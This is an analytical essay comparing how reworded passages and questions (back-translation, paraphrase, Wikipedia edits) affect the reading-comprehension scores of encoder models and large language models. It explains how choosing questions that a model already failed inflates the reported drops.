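The Wikipedia edits are the best comparison for back-translation, since both samples consist of failures. Wu and colleagues used a similar procedure for them, with two annotators and a third to settle disagreements. Kappa was 0.77, which implies agreement on about 94% of the examples if each annotator succeeded on about 86%. The researchers did not then remove cases where a model's answer was acceptable, so the 86% should be compared with back-translation's 27%, not its 21%.

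Differences in the checks may explain part of this gap. The edited passages came from SQuAD 2.0, where a blank is sometimes the correct answer. In one example, a vandal changed the number of the war in a sentence about Jacksonville's problems after World War II. The question asks what Jacksonville suffered from after World War I, which neither version of the passage answers. Two models correctly gave no answer before the edit but answered "rapid urban sprawl" afterwards. A person who left this question blank out of confusion would presumably have counted as correct. The researchers also accepted any human answer that contained a reference answer.

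However, these differences seem too small to explain most of the gap. People wrote the edits, usually in good English, while translation software sometimes garbled the sentence needed to answer the question. Failures on edited passages are therefore usually due to the model, while those on back-translated passages are often due to errors in the text.

### How well people score on altered passages

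The abstract of the 2023 study says "human performance remains high" on the paraphrased test set, but the paper gives no human EM or F1 for the final 158 questions. People set the standard for a valid example, and GPT-3.5-turbo then chose the questions, so nobody measured how well people do on the full set. The annotators' success on the 66 answerable questions can't serve as a human score either, since those questions were classed as answerable only because people had answered them. On the whole sample of 247, people succeeded 27% of the time.

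A real human score would require new people to answer the 158 questions, some from the original passages and some from the reworded ones. If many of the questions are invalid, people would probably do noticeably worse on the reworded passages.

Researchers have measured human scores for other kinds of alteration. For AdvRACE, annotators answered 50 questions from the original test and 50 from each altered version. One version adds distracting sentences to the passage, and another swaps neighbouring letters in some words of the passage and question.

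In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had experts make small edits to existing test examples, usually so that the right answer changed. In one passage from Quoref, a dataset about working out whom or what a phrase refers to, a secret agent called Matt Helm must stop Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets". The edit changes this to "even though he is armed with spy gadgets", so the gadgets belong to Tung-Tze instead of Helm. They made similar edits for ROPES, a dataset that tests whether a reader can apply what a passage explains to a new situation. To measure how well people did, the researchers answered at least 100 examples from each dataset themselves, before and after editing, and nobody answered examples they had written.

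| Test and alteration | People, original → altered | Model, original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| AdvRACE, distracting sentences | 100% → 89.8% | RoBERTa-large, 83.7% → 62.3% |
| AdvRACE, swapped letters | 100% → 94.0% | RoBERTa-large, 83.7% → 69.4% |
| Quoref contrast set, F1 | 95.2 → 88.4 | XLNet, 70.5 → 55.4 |
| ROPES contrast set, EM | 76.0 → 73.0 | RoBERTa, 47.7 → 32.5 |

None of these alterations is a paraphrase. Contrast sets are close to the opposite, because their changes usually alter the correct answer. The human samples are also small. In AdvRACE, a single question moves the human score by about two points. The researchers attribute people's mistakes there to ordinary misreading rather than to the alterations.

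Still, people lost between 3 and 10 points in these tests, even when experts had made the edits by hand, while the models lost between 14 and 21. People might also lose a few points on paraphrased passages, so the fairest measure of a model's weakness would be how much more it loses than people do on the same questions.

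## How far scores fall when all passages are reworded

The fairest measure of how well a model copes with rewording is its average score over all the reworded passages in a set, including those it handles easily. On such sets, encoder models usually lose less than 5% of their F1. Larger losses come from poor translations, adversarial paraphrases, or pairs of texts that differ in content as well as wording.

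### Twelve pivot languages

Wu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on ordinary SQuAD passages. They then tested it on all twelve of their back-translated versions of SQuAD 1.1 and on the original passages for the same questions.

| Pivot language | Original F1 | Reworded F1 | Point drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 93.99 | 92.51 | 1.5 | 1.57% |
| Swedish | 94.04 | 92.16 | 1.9 | 2.0% |
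| Dutch | 93.98 | 92.08 | 1.9 | 2.02% |
| German | 94.22 | 92.29 | 1.9 | 2.05% |
| Italian | 94.13 | 91.99 | 2.1 | 2.27% |
| French | 94.24 | 92.02 | 2.2 | 2.36% |
| Russian | 94.38 | 90.27 | 4.1 | 4.35% |
| Finnish | 94.62 | 90.22 | 4.4 | 4.65% |
| Indonesian | 94.53 | 89.54 | 5.0 | 5.28% |
| Chinese | 94.38 | 86.05 | 8.3 | 8.83% |
| Vietnamese | 95.06 | 82.89 | 12.2 | 12.8% |
| Hindi | 95.29 | 76.11 | 19.2 | 20.13% |

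The relative drop is below 2.5% for six of the languages, all from western or northern Europe. The average over all twelve is 5.7%, but Hindi and Vietnamese account for nearly half of that.

Exact match falls further than F1 for every language. With Finnish, it falls by 6.1 points and F1 by 4.4. Some of the extra loss is probably harmless. In the passage about corn production, back-translation added "severe" before "weather-related fluctuations". A model that included "severe" in its answer would score zero on exact match but 0.8 on F1.

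### Translation quality or distance from English

Scores fall almost thirteen times as much for Hindi as for Spanish. Wu and colleagues give no quality scores for the translations, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from poor translation and how much from Hindi's distance from English.

A language's distance from English does not explain its drop in scores well on its own. Hindi has the largest drop, though it belongs to the same language family as English. Finnish is unrelated to English and has a very different grammar, but its drop is close to that of Russian, which is related to English.

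The model's score seems to fall further when the translation changes more of the text. Translations that changed more left easier sets of questions, so the score on the original passages roughly indicates how much each translation changed. Ranking the languages by that score gives nearly the same order as ranking them by relative drop (the rank correlation is 0.94, where 1 would mean identical orders). The correlation doesn't show whether the changes were good paraphrases or mistakes.

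Finnish is a partial exception. It left the third-easiest set of questions but caused only the fifth-largest drop. It had the highest share of valid examples among the failures that people checked. That would make sense if the Finnish translations changed many words while keeping more of the facts.

Mistranslation is probably the main reason Hindi and Vietnamese are so far above the rest. Confirming this would require checking a good number of failures for each language separately.

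### A rough correction for broken passages

Since only 21% of the failures that people checked were valid, much of each drop may come from broken passages. A rough calculation gives what would remain for Finnish:

4.65% × 0.21 ≈ 1.0%

The drop shrinks from 4.4 points to about 0.9. This is an illustration and shouldn't be quoted as a result, because it depends on some doubtful assumptions.

The calculation assumes that the same 21% applies to every language, though the true share for Finnish is probably higher. If half of the Finnish failures were valid, the remaining drop would be 2.3%. The calculation gives 4.2% for Hindi, which is probably too high because bad translations likely caused more of the failures.

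The calculation also ignores answers that changed from wrong to right. The published drop is losses minus gains. Suppose that with the Finnish passages the model lost 6.4 points on some questions and gained 2 points on others. The valid losses would then be about 1.3 points instead of 0.9, but some of the gains should be subtracted from that. The researchers who used the ParaBank rewriter noticed that a paraphrase occasionally corrected a wrong answer, and they suggested that it might have removed distracting terms.

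Finally, the calculation assumes that every failure lowers F1 by the same amount, and it leaves out the questions removed by the answer-survival rule, on which the model may do worse. Even so, it is hard to infer a large effect from the results for the better translations, where scores fall by only 2% and errors in the text cause some of that drop.

### Sentence-by-sentence paraphrase

The ParaBank experiments also found little effect from ordinary paraphrase, which left the answer sentence unchanged. *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks* tested BERT and an older model, BiDAF (Bidirectional Attention Flow), which also marks an answer span. It used SQuAD and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions matched to Wikipedia articles.

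The researchers compared three ways of altering the passages. In models trained on clean text, replacing a quarter of the characters with lookalikes that people can't tell from the originals caused the most errors, followed by replacing a quarter of the words, then paraphrasing. They report error counts instead of F1 scores, so these results can't be compared directly with the back-translation drops.

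They also report no statistically significant results for paraphrase. They were comparing models trained on different amounts of altered text, so they may mean that the training made no difference, not that the paraphrases did no harm.

Strategic paraphrasing, which avoids the words that matter most to the model, had a clearer effect. It lowered F1 on 1,000 SQuAD questions from 89.96 to 84.55 (5.4 points, or 6.0%). This drop is an average over easy and hard questions, since the researchers did not choose them based on model failures. But some of the paraphrases lost facts, and the finding that 83% of paraphrases kept their meaning applies only to the plain ones.

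Although the attack was aimed at the model, it lowered scores by only 5.4 points, slightly more than translating through Indonesian and much less than translating through Chinese.

### Wikipedia edits

When people did the rewording, the drops were smaller still. In their study of Wikipedia's revision history, Wu and colleagues tested sixteen encoder models, from a version of ALBERT with 11 million parameters to RoBERTa-large with 355 million. On SQuAD 1.1, the relative F1 drop ranged from 0.21% to 1.0%, averaging about 0.5%. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, it ranged from 0.41% to 1.52%. Wu and colleagues call these drops negligible. They report only relative changes, so the drops in F1 points are unknown.

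On SQuAD 2.0, scores fell more on answerable questions than they did overall. The models lost 2.2% on average on answerable questions, and the worst affected, a large version of ALBERT, lost 3.06%. On unanswerable questions, ten of the sixteen models improved after the edits. DistilBERT, for instance, lost 2.76% on answerable questions but gained 1.71% on unanswerable ones, so its overall score fell by only 0.71%.

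The edits probably made some models more likely to give no answer. This lowers scores on answerable questions but raises them on unanswerable ones, so the two effects partly cancel out. It would also explain why scores fell more on answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 than on those in SQuAD 1.1, where a model always has to pick a span. The figure for answerable questions is more useful for judging how models handle rewording.

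Both studies tested RoBERTa-large on SQuAD 1.1, so the effects of editing and back-translation can be compared directly. The model lost 0.29% of its F1 on the edited passages and 1.57% on the passages translated through Spanish, its best result of the twelve.

The edits are a weaker test because many of them don't change the sentence the question depends on. Wu and colleagues compared 384 questions that at least one model got wrong after the edit with 384 that every model still got right. Among the answerable questions, the edit had changed the sentence containing the answer in 65.5% of the failures and 28.5% of the successes. The size of the edit, measured in bytes, had almost no relation to whether a model failed.

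Edits to the answer sentence were thus about 2.3 times as common among the failures. If the average loss rose by the same factor, models would lose around 5% on answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions whose answer sentence had changed. This estimate is crude, and some of those edits change facts or add material as well as rewording. But it suggests that the averages are very small partly because they include questions for which the edit hardly mattered.

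These drops need little correction for passages that the rewording broke, unlike the back-translation figures, because people could answer 86% of the questions in the sample of failures. Applying that rate to the 3.06% drop leaves 2.6%. Back-translation causes larger measured drops, but the part of each drop that reflects a real weakness in the model may be similar.

### Why DuoRC scores are so much lower

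Saha and colleagues report that the leading models of the time had an F1 of 37.42 on DuoRC, the dataset of paired film plots, compared with 86 on SQuAD. Most of this gap of almost 49 points has causes other than paraphrasing.

BiDAF's score of 37.42 covers both halves of DuoRC. In one half, the model is given the same plot that the crowdworkers used to write the questions, so the passage isn't reworded. The score also includes questions whose reference answers the workers wrote in their own words, and a model that can only select a span from the passage will often fail to match those answers.

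The SQuAD figure of 86 is also too high for a fair comparison, and seems to come from a stronger system than BiDAF. Gan and Ng (2019) measured BiDAF's F1 on the SQuAD development set at 77.46 in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*.

A better comparison uses BiDAF trained on the shorter plots and tested only on questions whose answers are spans. Its F1 was 57.49 when given the shorter plot and 36.82 when given the longer one, a drop of 20.7 points, or 36%. Even without rewording, the first score is 20 points below BiDAF's score on SQuAD, because film plots are harder for it than short encyclopedia paragraphs.

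The drop from one plot to the other also reflects more than paraphrasing, because the two plots differ in content and often have different reference answers. The information is more scattered in the longer plots, where the names and key phrases of the question are on average 45 words from those of the answer, compared with 13 in the shorter plots. The key phrases of both question and answer appear in the text for 59% of the questions on the shorter plots, but only 12% on the longer ones.

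Length doesn't seem to be the main problem. Saha and colleagues cut each longer plot to about the length of a shorter one, keeping the text around the correct answer. F1 was only 4.3 points higher than when an automatic method picked out relevant sentences, and a wide gap remained.

The training results give another reason to doubt that unfamiliar wording explains the drop. BiDAF scored 27.57 on the longer plots after training on them, but 36.82 after training on the shorter ones. Training on both raised the score only to 39.34. If wording were the main difficulty, training on the longer plots should have helped more. The answers for the longer plots may be noisy, or they may require inferences BiDAF couldn't learn.

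### Rewording the question instead

Experiments that reword the question instead of the passage give a rough idea of how far scores might fall. They are easier to control because people can check a single sentence quickly and the passage containing the answer stays the same.

Gan and Ng made two sets of reworded SQuAD questions. For the first, they trained a neural network to paraphrase a question using a suggested word or phrase. They kept a paraphrase only if two crowdworkers agreed that it meant the same as the original, which left 1,062 questions. They did not use any reading comprehension model to make the set.

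The changes are often slight. One question asks "What was happening to subscriber numbers in other areas of Europe?", and the paraphrase replaces "happening to" with "going on with", which changed a model's answer from "flattened" to "growth". Over the whole set, BERT's F1 fell from 90.78 to 87.63, a relative drop of 3.5%. Two older models, BiDAF and DrQA, lost 4.3% and 2.6%.

People had approved every question, so little of this drop should come from broken paraphrases. The drop is larger than the 1% left after the rough correction for Finnish, although the models are different. Rewording the question may do more harm because questions are so short that a single changed word can be a large part of what the model has to match with the passage.

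For the second set, Gan and Ng rewrote 56 questions by hand, using words that appear in the passage near a tempting wrong answer. According to one passage, *Doctor Who* episodes "have been televised since 1963" and filming for high-definition television (HDTV) began in 2009. The model correctly answered 2009 when asked in what year the programme began "being shown in HDTV". When the question was changed to "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", it answered 1963.

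BERT's F1 fell by 26.1 points on this set, DrQA's by 32.1 and BiDAF's by 43.3. The set is small, and BERT's drop in exact match is a net loss of 14 questions, but the difference from the first set is too large to be due to sampling chance. When someone chose the words to mislead it, BERT lost about eight times as many points as on the first set, so the size of a drop depends heavily on how researchers choose the new wording.

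*DuReader_robust* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) measured how often models change their answers when a question is reworded, using Chinese questions from the search engine Baidu. One passage explains that opaque amber costs more than clear amber. BERT answered correctly when asked which is "more expensive", but chose clear amber when the question asked which has "the higher price" and named the two kinds in the opposite order. Across about 1,200 reworded questions, BERT changed 22.7% of its answers, Baidu's ERNIE model 19.9% and RoBERTa-large 16.4%. The models changed their answers more often when more of the question's words had changed.

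These percentages count changed answers, including any that changed from wrong to right, so they aren't drops in score. They are also too high to represent ordinary rewording, since Tang and colleagues chose half of the questions because a model based on ERNIE or RoBERTa had given a different answer to the paraphrase. They chose the other half without reference to any model, but the published percentages combine both halves.

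### The drops side by side

All point drops in this table are in F1.

| Study | Model | Method | Point drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | RoBERTa-large | Passage translated through Spanish | 1.5 | 1.6% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | RoBERTa-large | Passage translated through Finnish | 4.4 | 4.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | RoBERTa-large | Passage translated through Hindi | 19.2 | 20.1% |
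| *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks* | BERT; BiDAF | Plain paraphrase of sentences without the answer | Not given (no large increase in errors) | Not given |
| *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks* | Not named | Strategic paraphrase of the passage | 5.4 | 6.0% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Sixteen encoder models | Wikipedia edits, SQuAD 1.1 | Not given | 0.2–1.0% |
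| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Sixteen encoder models | Wikipedia edits, answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions | Not given | 1.4–3.1% |
| Saha and colleagues | BiDAF | A different author's plot of the same film | 20.7 | 36.0% |
| Gan and Ng | BERT | Question paraphrased, meaning checked by people | 3.2 | 3.5% |
| Gan and Ng | BERT | Question reworded to mislead | 26.1 | 29.3% |
| Tang and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | Question paraphrased, half selected by model behaviour | Not comparable (16.4% of answers changed) | Not comparable |

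## How far scores fall on questions chosen because a model failed them

Encoder models usually lose less than 5% of their F1 when researchers reword every passage in a set. The 2023 study used similar models and the same back-translation method, but measured its headline drops of more than 41% on questions chosen because one model had failed them.

### The 158 questions

Wu and colleagues built the final set from the 182 RoBERTa-large failures that their GPT-3.5-turbo filter accepted. When a passage appeared in more than one translation, they kept the version with the most surviving questions. In a tie, they kept the version that shared the fewest words with its questions, which makes the set a little harder for a model that finds answers by matching words. This left 150 passages and 158 questions.

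They then tested six encoder models on these questions, with the original and the reworded passages:

| Model | EM, original | EM, reworded | F1, original | F1, reworded | F1 point drop | Relative F1 drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 100 | 0 | 100 | 14.93 | 85.1 | 85.1% |
| DistilBERT | 66.46 | 27.22 | 73.50 | 39.05 | 34.5 | 46.9% |
| BERT-large | 75.32 | 32.91 | 81.70 | 40.69 | 41.0 | 50.2% |
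| SpanBERT-large | 77.85 | 32.91 | 84.72 | 42.62 | 42.1 | 49.7% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 88.61 | 44.30 | 92.64 | 54.16 | 38.5 | 41.5% |
| DeBERTa-large | 89.24 | 41.14 | 93.58 | 49.74 | 43.8 | 46.9% |

The set includes only questions that RoBERTa-large answered correctly on the original passage and wrongly on the reworded one, so the model's exact match scores are necessarily 100 and 0.

RoBERTa-large's F1 on the reworded passages is above zero because some of its wrong answers contain correct words. On the mistranslated Sudbury passage, for example, the correct answer was "governments". The model began its answer with that word but continued to the end of the next sentence. The researchers labelled this a valid failure, though the model had found the right place in the passage.

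The scores of the other five models matter most, because those models' errors played no part in choosing the questions. Their F1 fell by 41.5% to 50.2%. DeBERTa-large answered 141 of the 158 questions exactly right on the original passages and 65 on the reworded ones.

The set is too small to rank the models. Wu and colleagues point out that ALBERT clearly beat DeBERTa on the reworded passages after scoring slightly lower on the originals, but its lead was only five exact matches (70 against 65), which could easily be chance.

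### Failures that models share

If DeBERTa's errors were unrelated to RoBERTa's, DeBERTa should score about as well on these questions as on the full back-translated sets. Wu and colleagues don't report its score on the full sets, but RoBERTa-large, a model of similar strength, scored between 77 and 88 EM on them for the same five pivot languages. DeBERTa scored only 41 on the selected questions, so the two models must fail many of the same ones.

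In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern without rewording any passages. They asked crowdworkers to write questions on SQuAD passages while a model tried to answer them, and kept only the questions the model got wrong, using BiDAF, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large in separate rounds. On the questions written to defeat RoBERTa, a BERT model trained on SQuAD had an F1 of 28.9, against 86.9 on ordinary SQuAD questions. A newly trained RoBERTa scored 26.7 on the same questions.

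Questions chosen because a weak model failed them lowered a strong model's score less. RoBERTa's F1 was 64.3 on the questions failed by BiDAF, the oldest and weakest of the three models. Since RoBERTa-large is a strong model, weaker models such as DistilBERT would probably fail many of the 158 questions chosen from its failures simply because those questions are hard.

The scores on the original passages show some sign of this. BERT-large had an EM of 75.3 on them, while Bartolo and colleagues measured 82.7 for BERT-large on SQuAD's full development set. The 158 questions were apparently harder than average, although choosing ones that RoBERTa-large had answered correctly should have made them easier. The reason may be that a small change of wording is most likely to change a model's answer when the model was barely getting the question right.

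Some of RoBERTa's failures are also due to chance in a single training run. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each of their three models ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the training examples. The original models scored 0 EM on the development questions written to make them fail. The retrained copies averaged 10.7 for BiDAF, 15.7 for RoBERTa and 19.7 for BERT. A retrained RoBERTa-large would probably also get some of the 158 reworded questions right and miss some of the originals.

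### How selection changes the scores

An invented example shows why a score on selected questions can't be read as an error rate. Suppose three models answer 1,000 questions correctly on the original passages. After rewording, models A and B each get 50 wrong (5%), including 15 that both get wrong. Model C is better and gets only 30 wrong, but 25 of those are also among A's errors. A researcher then builds a test from the 50 questions that A got wrong:

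| Model | Errors on all 1,000 | Score on all 1,000 | Errors on the selected 50 | Score on the selected 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 95% | 50 | 0% |
| B | 50 | 95% | 15 | 70% |
| C | 30 | 97% | 25 | 50% |

On questions chosen because model A got them wrong, A scores 0% and model B scores 70%, although the two are equally good overall. If the researcher had chosen the questions B got wrong instead, their scores would be reversed. Model C makes the fewest errors of the three overall, but it scores lower than B on the chosen questions because it shares more errors with A.

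The share of the selected questions that another model gets wrong is

P(B wrong | A wrong) = P(both wrong) / P(A wrong)

B gets 15 of the 50 questions chosen because A failed them wrong, or 30%, although it gets only 5% of all the questions wrong. The selected test therefore measures how much B's errors overlap with A's, and it leaves out the 35 questions that B gets wrong and A gets right.

The study of Wikipedia edits shows how large this effect can be with real models. Wu and colleagues first tested encoder models on every edited SQuAD 1.1 passage that kept its answers, then searched for the questions on which such models failed. The search produced a challenge set of 234 questions on 184 passages. The relative F1 drops for six of the models were:

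| Model | All edited passages | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.60% | 32.4% |
| BERT-large (cased) | 0.63% | 16.1% |
| SpanBERT-large | 0.51% | 15.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.29% | 11.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge (version 2) | 0.46% | 12.1% |
| DeBERTa-large | 0.52% | 15.2% |

Both columns cover the same models and the same kind of edit, but the drops are 25 to 54 times as large on the challenge set. Its questions were chosen because encoder models got them wrong, so part of each drop results from that selection, as with RoBERTa-large in 2023.

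Choosing questions because a model failed them can turn a drop of half a percent into one of 15%, so the 2023 figures of 41% to 50% are compatible with the drops of a few percent on most of the unselected back-translated sets.

### How much bad questions could explain

Models could also fail the same questions because the questions are bad. If back-translation destroyed the answer, every model will probably get the question wrong, and this will look like a shared weakness. A rough limit on how much of DeBERTa's drop this could explain can be calculated from published figures, though Wu and colleagues don't do so.

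At the filter's reported precision of 0.69, about 109 of the 158 questions are sound and 49 are not. DeBERTa had 65 exact matches on the reworded passages. Suppose, in its favour, that it failed all 49 unsound questions, so that all 65 matches were on sound ones:

65 / 109 = 59.6%

So DeBERTa answered at most about 60% of the sound questions exactly right after rewording, compared with 89% of all 158 questions on the original passages. By the same reasoning, its F1 score was at most 72 after rewording, compared with 93.6 on the originals.

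The comparison with 89% isn't quite fair, because nobody knows how DeBERTa did on just the sound questions in their original wording. It missed 17 of the 158 originals. Even if all 17 were among the sound questions, it would have scored 92 out of 109 on those, or 84%, and the drop would still be about 25 points.

The 60% figure is also subject to sampling error because it is based on only 109 sound questions. If these were a random sample of similar questions, the margin of error would be about nine points either way. The upper end, 69%, is still well below 84%.

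The filter's precision matters much more. The 0.69 figure is probably too high. If the precision were 0.41, as it was across all twelve languages, only about 65 of the 158 questions would be sound. DeBERTa had 65 exact matches, so it could have answered every sound question correctly. The limit no longer shows a drop from 89% if the precision is below about 0.46.

DeBERTa probably didn't fail all 49 unsound questions. Models sometimes give the expected answer even when people think the passage no longer supports it, as GPT-3.5-turbo did with John Sutcliffe. If DeBERTa did this on 10 of the unsound questions, it correctly answered only 55 of the 109 sound ones, or 50%.

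Wu and colleagues also read 50 of the reworded examples that models had failed. In "a small proportion" of them, the meaning had changed or the model's answer was arguably correct, so they concede they may be underestimating the models. They don't give a count, but "a small proportion" suggests a precision nearer 0.69 than 0.41.

The shared weakness is therefore probably real, though its size will stay very uncertain until someone checks all 158 questions by hand.

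### Whether such tests are fair

The main argument for choosing questions this way is that it takes less work to find weaknesses. Going by the rough correction for Finnish back-translation, a checker would have to read about a hundred random questions to find one valid failure. Among the questions RoBERTa-large had already failed, about one in five was a valid failure.

Bartolo and colleagues argue that a model can also help people write better tests. Their crowdworkers' questions were more varied than SQuAD's and used more paraphrasing, and fewer could be answered by finding a sentence that states the answer. Collecting and checking 36,000 questions cost about $27,000, or 75 cents each.

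However, the questions that stronger models failed were also harder for people. Human F1 was 78.5 on the test questions written against BiDAF, 76.9 on those against BERT and 73.7 on those against RoBERTa. People still scored far higher than the models, but a model's score on such questions needs to be compared with a human score.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to using such tests as benchmarks. They argue that a new model can reach the top of the ranking by making different errors rather than fewer, as B does in the invented example. This would give researchers a reason to build models that are merely different. Choosing only failures can also remove whole kinds of language that the selecting model handles but another model might not. Any imperfect model would score zero on a test made entirely of its own errors.

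Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested some of these worries with 18 models. They used four datasets, two of them about whether one sentence follows from another and two of them multiple-choice tests of common sense. For each model in turn, they removed the easy questions with a procedure called AFLite:

1. Partly train the selecting model, and use it to convert each question into a list of numbers.
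2. Train 64 simple classifiers on these numbers, each using a different random part of the training data.
3. Remove every test question that at least 75% of the classifiers answer correctly.
4. Repeat until a round removes few training examples.

The questions left after filtering were harder for nearly all the models, and filtering with a stronger model generally left harder questions. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model, none scored above 45%. Guessing would give about 33%.

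But the ranking of the models depended on which model was used to select the questions. A model typically dropped several places when the researchers filtered the questions with the same pretrained model, except for the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. No model rose in this situation. Part of the instability may be noise, since the scores were so close after filtering that a few questions could change a model's rank.

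The filtering also favoured questions that people disagreed about. Five crowdworkers labelled each MNLI question, and on average 88.5% of their labels agreed with the accepted answer. On the questions left after filtering with the strongest model, agreement fell to 73.2%. Phang and colleagues can't tell whether these questions are hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. Choosing questions that a model fails on back-translated passages has a similar effect, because it gathers the passages that back-translation broke.

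Phang and colleagues also tested their 18 models on Bartolo and colleagues' questions. These were harder for every model, and seemed slightly harder still for the model that had helped select them. The 18 included only two of the models used to select questions, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion.

None of these experiments involved rewording, but the objections apply to the 2023 set too. That set is very unfair to RoBERTa-large and may be somewhat unfair to models whose errors resemble RoBERTa's. ALBERT's smaller drop could mean that it copes better with paraphrase, or only that its errors are different from RoBERTa's.

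The critics still see some use for these tests. Phang and colleagues consider them a workable way to make harder benchmarks if researchers test a wide range of models and don't judge difficulty by the score of the model used to select the questions. Bowman and Dahl suggest using an ordinary benchmark for regular testing and holding occasional contests to see how hard it is to find valid questions that each system gets wrong. Such contests would treat the models more equally, because testers would search for the weaknesses of every model.

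The objections matter most when someone uses a selected set to rank models or to estimate how often they fail. But a selected set of sound questions is good evidence of whether rewording can mislead several models in the same way.

### How to report a selected set

A report should first give the selection rule, including what counted as a failure. In 2023, an answer with some correct words could count as wrong. Wu and colleagues used a stricter definition for the failures they analysed in the study of Wikipedia edits, where they counted a model as wrong on a question that had an answer only if it declined to answer or its answer shared no words with a reference answer.

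The report should also name the selecting model and keep its score separate from the others. Including RoBERTa-large's 85% drop, on questions chosen because it failed them, would inflate the mean relative drop from 47% for the other five models to 53% for all six. Bartolo and colleagues recommend selecting questions with several models, which makes the set depend less on the quirks of one training run.

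The 158 selected questions are 1.5% of the 10,570 in SQuAD 1.1's development set. This share isn't an error rate, because each question could be selected through any of five translations and the filter may have rejected some valid failures.

Finally, researchers should test the same models on a random sample of the reworded questions, or on all of them. Wu and colleagues did this for RoBERTa-large in 2023 but not for the other five models, so there is no back-translation score for DeBERTa on a random sample or the full set to compare with its drop of 47%. Their later study reports both kinds of result for the encoder models, so the effect of selection is visible there.

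A random sample has to be much larger than 158 questions to measure a small drop. Suppose rewording turns 7% of a model's answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, a net loss of five points. The margin of error would be about 4.6 points either way with 158 questions, nearly as large as the drop, and about 1.8 points with 1,000. Running a model on every reworded question takes little effort, so a sample is needed mainly for the human check.

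## Whether large language models hold up better

When researchers replace SQuAD passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history, large language models usually lose less than 1% of their score, about the same as encoder models. They lose much more on questions that encoder models failed, so the two kinds of model seem to share some weaknesses. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from tests that reword the questions instead of the passages.

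### GPT-3.5-turbo as a reader

Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the same 247 questions on back-translated passages that they had given to people. The model had probably seen the Wikipedia articles in training. To get it to answer from the passage and not from memory, the researchers presented the passage in the prompt as something a man called Bob had said, and asked the question "in Bob's opinion".

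The model still replied "I do not know" to the question about the Sudbury schools, although both annotators had answered it. This looks like a real reading failure, because the answer, "governments", is right next to "schools" in the passage, and the mistranslation elsewhere in the sentence doesn't affect it.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model is still far from human-level understanding. But the test doesn't show how much the rewording lowered the model's score, because there is no score for the same questions on the original passages. The test also used only questions that RoBERTa-large had failed, 247 in all.

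The precision of 0.41 means that people couldn't answer 59% of the questions that the model got right, so it doesn't measure the model's reading accuracy. The model may have guessed more freely than the annotators, or relied on memorized Wikipedia articles despite the prompt.

### Inclusion match

The 2025 study of Wikipedia edits tested 22 large language models. It scored them by inclusion match, which counts a response as correct if it contains one of the reference answers. Exact match would be too strict for these models, because they often reply in full sentences even when the prompt asks for the shortest possible span. For unanswerable questions, the researchers checked responses for a list of phrases that signal a refusal, such as "unanswerable" and "it is not possible".

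Inclusion match doesn't penalise extra words. RoBERTa-large's overlong answer on the Sudbury passage scored zero on exact match but would count as correct on inclusion match. A model that named two people when only one was right would also get full credit. Some errors that lower an encoder model's F1 therefore don't affect a large language model's inclusion match score, so drops in the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

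### Wikipedia edits

The researchers ran some of the large language models on all the edited passages, without choosing questions based on whether models had failed them. On SQuAD 1.1, five of six models lost between 0.4% and 1.0% of their score, and Mistral-7B gained 0.4%. The average loss was about 0.6%, compared with about 0.5% for the sixteen encoder models. On SQuAD 2.0, Falcon-7B lost 5.4%, while the other five ranged from a loss of 1.3% to a gain of 0.4%.

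These are the best figures for ordinary edits, and they don't show large language models coping better than encoders. But the encoders had lost so little that there was little room for improvement.

The drops were larger on the two challenge sets, which contain questions chosen because encoder models failed them:

| Model | SQuAD 1.1 set | Relative drop | SQuAD 2.0 set | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
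| GPT-4o | 93.16 → 85.90 | 7.8% | 80.09 → 75.11 | 6.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.03 → 83.33 | 8.5% | 51.58 → 47.06 | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.31 → 81.62 | 11.6% | 80.54 → 74.21 | 7.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.61 → 73.93 | 15.6% | 61.31 → 55.43 | 9.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 82.05 → 68.38 | 16.7% | 59.95 → 57.01 | 4.9% |
| Falcon-7B | 53.42 → 50.00 | 6.4% | 32.81 → 23.53 | 28.3% |

On the 234 questions in the SQuAD 1.1 set, GPT-4o went from 218 correct answers to 201 when the passages were paraphrased, a net loss of 17. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo had a net loss of 18, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 32. Among the encoders, RoBERTa-large lost 30 exact matches and DeBERTa-large lost 35.

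GPT-4o's loss is about half that of the strong encoders, but this doesn't prove that it reads more robustly. The questions were selected based on the encoders' errors, which biased the comparison against them, and GPT-4o was scored more leniently. Flan-T5 allows a fairer comparison because it generates text but was scored by F1, and its errors didn't affect the selection. Its four versions lost between 11% and 14%, about as much as the better encoders.

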